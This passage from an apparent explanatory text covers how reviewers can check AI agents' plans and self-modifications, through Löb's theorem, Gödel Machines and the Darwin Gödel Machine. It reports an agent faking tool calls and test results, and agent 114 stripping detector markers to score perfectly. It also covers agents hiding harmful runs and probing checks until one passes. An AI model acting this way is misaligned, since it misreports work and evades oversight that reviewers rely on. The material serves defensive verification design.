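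A simulation report is only a claim that the runs took place. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. When its record of earlier work got very long, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text instead of making the call. In one case it listed six passing tests with a running time of 0.001 seconds and concluded that it had fixed the problem, although no test had run.

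If the agent supplies the starting states and random seeds, the reviewer can repeat some of the runs. A reviewer who repeats 50 of the 1,000 runs, chosen at random, has a more than 99% chance of finding a misreported run if the agent misreported 100 of them, but only a 5% chance if it misreported one.

An agent can also mislead with accurate records by leaving out the harmful runs. If the script does harm in 10% of runs, the agent needs about 1,111 runs to collect 1,000 clean ones, and each of those will be clean again when the reviewer repeats it. The reviewer can prevent this by choosing the seeds and starting states.

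Even then, rerunning the simulation shows only that the agent reported its results honestly. If the simulator leaves out links between folders, the reviewer's rollouts will miss them too. Rechecking a proof has the same limit, since it won't reveal links that the proof's model leaves out.

### Löb's theorem

An agent may also want to rely on proofs that nobody has written yet. Suppose it takes only actions it can prove safe, and is considering installing a new version of itself that follows the same rule. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 makes it hard for the agent to justify the installation by reasoning that whatever the new version proves safe is safe.

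Let *T* be a formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and write □*A* for "*T* has a proof of *A*". The statement □*A* → *A* then means "if *T* has a proof of *A*, then *A* is true". Anyone who trusts *T* believes this for every *A*. Löb's theorem is that if *T* can prove □*A* → *A*, it can also prove *A*.

The argument uses a statement *L* that refers to itself: "if *T* has a proof of *L*, then *A*". Logicians have a standard way to construct such statements.

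1. Assume that *T* proves □*A* → *A*.
2. If *T* had a proof of *L*, it could check that proof and so prove □*L* as well. Together, *L* and □*L* give *A*, so *T* would have a proof of *A*. *T* can follow this reasoning itself, so it proves □*L* → □*A*.
3. Combining the first two steps, *T* proves □*L* → *A*.
4. But □*L* → *A* is what *L* means, so *T* has now proved *L*.
5. *T* can check that proof, so it proves □*L*.
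6. By step 3, *T* proves *A*.

For any statement *A*, such as "deleting the shared folder is harmless", a system that can prove that its own proofs of *A* are trustworthy can also prove *A*. If it could prove its proofs trustworthy for every statement, it could prove every statement, including 0 = 1. A consistent system can therefore do so only for statements it can prove anyway.

### Approving a successor

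*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) applies this to an agent that builds others like itself. The old agent knows that the new one will take an action *b* only if *T* proves that *b* is safe. To conclude that *b* is safe, it needs □safe(*b*) → safe(*b*), which by Löb's theorem *T* can prove only if it already proves that *b* is safe. The old agent would therefore have to prove in advance that each action the new one might take is safe, including its responses to situations that nobody has foreseen. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) stresses that future versions may be far more capable than the agent that has to approve them.

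The obstacle also affects an agent that relies on an assistant to find proofs. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013), a machine builds an assistant that uses the same system *T* and reports when it has proved a statement *A*. The machine can't act on the report, because it can't infer *A* from the fact that *T* has a proof of *A*. It can ask for the proof and check it line by line, or its designers can change its rules so that knowing a proof exists is enough to infer *A*.

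Changing the rules works for a single statement but not in general. The machine may be able to prove that it has a proof of a statement for each number *n*, yet be unable to prove the statement for all *n*. Weaver shows that no consistent system of this kind can always get from the first to the second. *T* can prove that, for each *n*, it has a proof that the *n*th possible proof doesn't establish 0 = 1. If it could then prove that no possible proof establishes 0 = 1, it would have proved its own consistency, which Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 to be impossible.

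Several partial remedies exist:

- The old agent can use a stronger system than its successor. If *T*₁ is *T* plus the assumption that *T*'s proofs are true, an agent using *T*₁ can approve one using *T*. But each generation has to be weaker than the last, and the agent with the weakest system can't approve a successor.
- Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found a way to avoid running out. Their agents share an unknown number *k*. If *k* is above zero, an agent may trust its successor's proofs after lowering *k* by one. Seen from outside, *k* can be as large as anyone likes, but it isn't clear what *k* would mean to a real agent.
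- Weaver replaces "true" with "assertible", meaning that a perfect justification exists. His system can prove that everything it proves is assertible. It can't go from "*A* is assertible" to *A*, so the agent's rules have to let it act on assertibility alone.
- *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) weakens the usual rules for reasoning about one's own knowledge and belief until Löb's argument no longer goes through.

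Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the theorem doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) used this in *Understanding Trust* to prove that certain agents never strictly prefer to modify themselves. Their proof requires that an agent's results depend only on what it does, not on how its code is written. One of their theorems also requires that the agent's separate decisions never work against each other, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable". An agent that doesn't want to change itself may still be unsafe to begin with.

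Löb's theorem doesn't prevent an outside checker from certifying a single action. The checker receives the whole proof that *b* is safe and checks each line, so it never has to infer that *b* is safe from the fact that a proof exists. People include the checker in the trusted base for reasons outside the system, such as its small size and its record.

An outside checker also avoids most of the successor problem. If every version of the agent can act only through the same checker, developers don't have to prove that the next version reasons well, but they do have to show that it can't bypass or alter the checker. Whether it can depends on the sandbox around the agent.

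### Agents that predict themselves

An agent that simulates its plans has a related problem when its own later choices affect the outcome. An exact simulation of next week includes the simulations the agent will run that week, and each of those includes others. If simulating the agent takes at least as long as the agent takes to think, the first simulation can never finish. In practice the agent has to use a rougher model of itself or assume that it will do nothing afterwards, as Krakovna and colleagues did when they compared rollouts.

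A prediction can also come true only because the agent believes it. In an example from Demski and colleagues, an agent chooses twice between a red and a green button, and someone erases its memory of the first choice. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it predicts that its other choice is red, it does best to press red, although two greens would pay twice as much.

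Proof can sometimes settle a question that simulation can't. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) considers a program that cooperates if it finds a proof, of limited length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. If two copies of this program tried to simulate each other, neither would finish. But it follows from their code that if a short enough proof of their cooperation exists, both will find it and cooperate. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length shows that such a proof does exist, provided the programs can search for long enough, so both cooperate.

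The same reasoning can make an agent act without a good reason. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) discusses how an agent should respond to a proof, in its own logical system, that it will take a certain action. Suppose its code makes it comply with such proofs. Then "if I can prove that I will delete the folder, I will delete it" follows from the code, and Löb's theorem gives a proof that the agent will delete the folder. An agent willing to defy such proofs can run into other paradoxes.

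The program described earlier defeated its predictor by running it and doing the opposite. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov et al., 2026) applies this to an automatic gate that accepts or rejects an agent's updates to itself. The paper constructs an update that runs the gate on the update's own code, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so either decision is wrong. A gate that flips coins can't be right at least two thirds of the time on every update either, because a program could then work through all the gate's possible coin flips and always get the right answer, which this update makes impossible.

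A time limit stops this trick. If the gate simulates several updates for *T* steps each, running the gate takes more than *T* steps. An update that runs the gate will therefore time out and fail the test.

The simplest precaution for a reviewer is to freeze the plan before predicting its effects and not show the agent the prediction. If the agent reads the prediction and changes the plan, the certificate no longer applies.

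### A machine that proves its improvements

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a design for an agent that would rewrite itself only when a proof justified the change. The agent starts with one program for its ordinary work and another that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, what it knows about its surroundings, and how to measure success, taking computing time into account.

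The proof searcher looks for new code together with a proof that switching to it now will bring more success than leaving the agent as it is. When it finds both, the agent switches to the new code, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher. If left as it is, the agent would keep searching for something better, so the proof also has to show that switching now is better than waiting.

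Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove useful. Moser and colleagues show that a system that accepts only provable improvements misses infinitely many real ones, however much time it has. For example, suppose an update is an improvement exactly when the old program never produces a certain answer. Even if the old program runs forever without producing it, there may be no proof that it never will.

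*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) raises a different objection, that an agent's proofs about its surroundings are no more reliable than statistics, because they rest on assumed probabilities. The objection applies to proofs that an update will make the agent more successful in the world, but not to proofs about code alone.

### A machine that tests them

Zhang and colleagues considered such proofs impossible in practice. For example, giving an agent a new search tool may help or confuse it, depending on how its language model was trained. Their Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead.

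It starts with one coding agent, built around a language model that stays the same throughout. The agent can run commands and edit files, including its own code. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. That agent reads the logs of its own tests, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code.
3. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it does well enough, it gets more, up to 200 on one of the two benchmarks.
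4. The new agent joins the archive if it still runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks it attempted on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, up from 20% for the first agent. On the full Polyglot benchmark, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks. The improvements also helped other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent scored 19% and the best one 59.5%.

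The best agent scored 38% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used to select it, 7 points more than on the full benchmark. The first agent had scored about the same on both, so the 50 tasks weren't simply easier. Some of the apparent gain probably came from choosing the luckiest of many agents.

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to reduce the false reports of tool use. Their software added a marker to the record whenever an agent really used a tool. If a marker appeared in the model's own text, the model must have been imitating a tool call. The agents couldn't see the code that looked for these markers.

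Agent 114 quickly got a perfect score of 2.0 by removing the markers from its record, despite instructions not to change them. The detector then had nothing to find, and the false reports continued. Agent 96 scored 1.67 without cheating. Cheating was more common when the agents could see the detection code, but agent 114 cheated even though the code was hidden.

Later systems have mostly continued to rely on testing instead of proof. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), chooses agents by how well their descendants perform. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), an exact measure of that performance would be enough to imitate Schmidhuber's machine under certain assumptions, but a real system has only an estimate.

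In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let agents also rewrite the procedure that proposes improvements. The agents got better at programming, reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots. What they learned about improving themselves also carried over to grading mathematics. In the main experiments, the agents still couldn't change how the system scored them or how it chose which of them to develop further.

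### When every update passes and the agent gets worse

Even honest tests can lead a series of updates in the wrong direction. Moser and colleagues describe a benchmark with a time limit, in which each update makes the agent fast at one task and unable to do another. The table shows this for ten tasks.

| Updates accepted | Solved within the limit | Solved, but too slowly | Not solved | Benchmark score | Tasks the agent can do |
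|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each update the gate accepts meets its standard, and nobody is cheating. Occasionally repeating the benchmark with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

### What happens when an agent keeps trying

Suppose a check misses 1% of harmful plans, and the misses are independent. If an agent submits one harmful plan, the chance that it passes is 1%. If the agent submits 100, the chance that at least one passes is

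1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

| Share of harmful plans missed | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99.996% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

The agent doesn't have to be malicious. One that keeps revising a harmful plan until the check accepts it has the same effect.

If the 100 plans are nearly identical, the check will probably treat them all alike and the risk stays close to 1%. But an agent that learns from its rejections can do much better than chance. Suppose a plan has ten yes-or-no settings and only one combination passes the check. The agent needs about 512 attempts on average if it learns only whether each plan was accepted, but at most 11 if each rejection identifies a wrong setting. Honest agents need these explanations too, so the Airlock gives reasons when it refuses a call.

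Choosing the plan with the best predicted result has a similar effect. Suppose 1,000 plans would each do 1,000 euros of damage, and a simulator's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 200 euros. The lowest estimate will be about 350 euros, and the agent will choose that plan even though it would do as much damage as the others.

Proof checking doesn't fail at random like this. If the model matches the machine and the checker is sound, a harmful plan has no valid proof, so a million attempts are no more dangerous than one. But if either has a gap, an agent that searches for it tends to find it, as AI models did with Lean in 2026. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 2% chance of a gap that the agent could exploit. An honest agent that submits one proof will hardly ever hit it, so the risk is far below 2%. If the agent searches for anything that passes, the risk rises towards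 2% but can't exceed it.

### Setting the terms of the check

Someone other than the agent should supply the specification, the checker, and the records that the checker reads. Agent 114 never touched the detector, but the detector relied on markers that the agent's own code produced.

The reviewer should also limit the number of attempts. If a check misses a share *m* of harmful plans and the acceptable risk is *r*, the limit is roughly *r*/*m*. With a 1% miss rate and an acceptable risk of 5%, the limit is about five attempts. The count has to include attempts by other copies of the agent and attempts made before a restart.

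An agent with its own copy of the simulator can try thousands of plans in private and submit only the one that passes. The reviewer should therefore keep some test cases secret and replace them once the agent has learned anything about them. There is less reason to restrict private attempts at proofs, because the agent needs a checker to find one.

Finally, a reviewer should read the rejected plans. With a 1% miss rate, a persistent agent will on average have 99 harmful plans rejected before one passes. If the reviewer recognises the first of these and stops the agent, the agent gets only one chance to pass a harmful plan, so the risk falls from 63% back to 1%.

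Reviewing the rejections takes a lot of work if the check raises many false alarms, so the reviewer may have to start with the rejected actions that would have done the most harm. In the travel contract, the Airlock blocked the passport from being sent to an address that came from an email. The passport was safe, but the family would still want to know that somebody had tried to get it.
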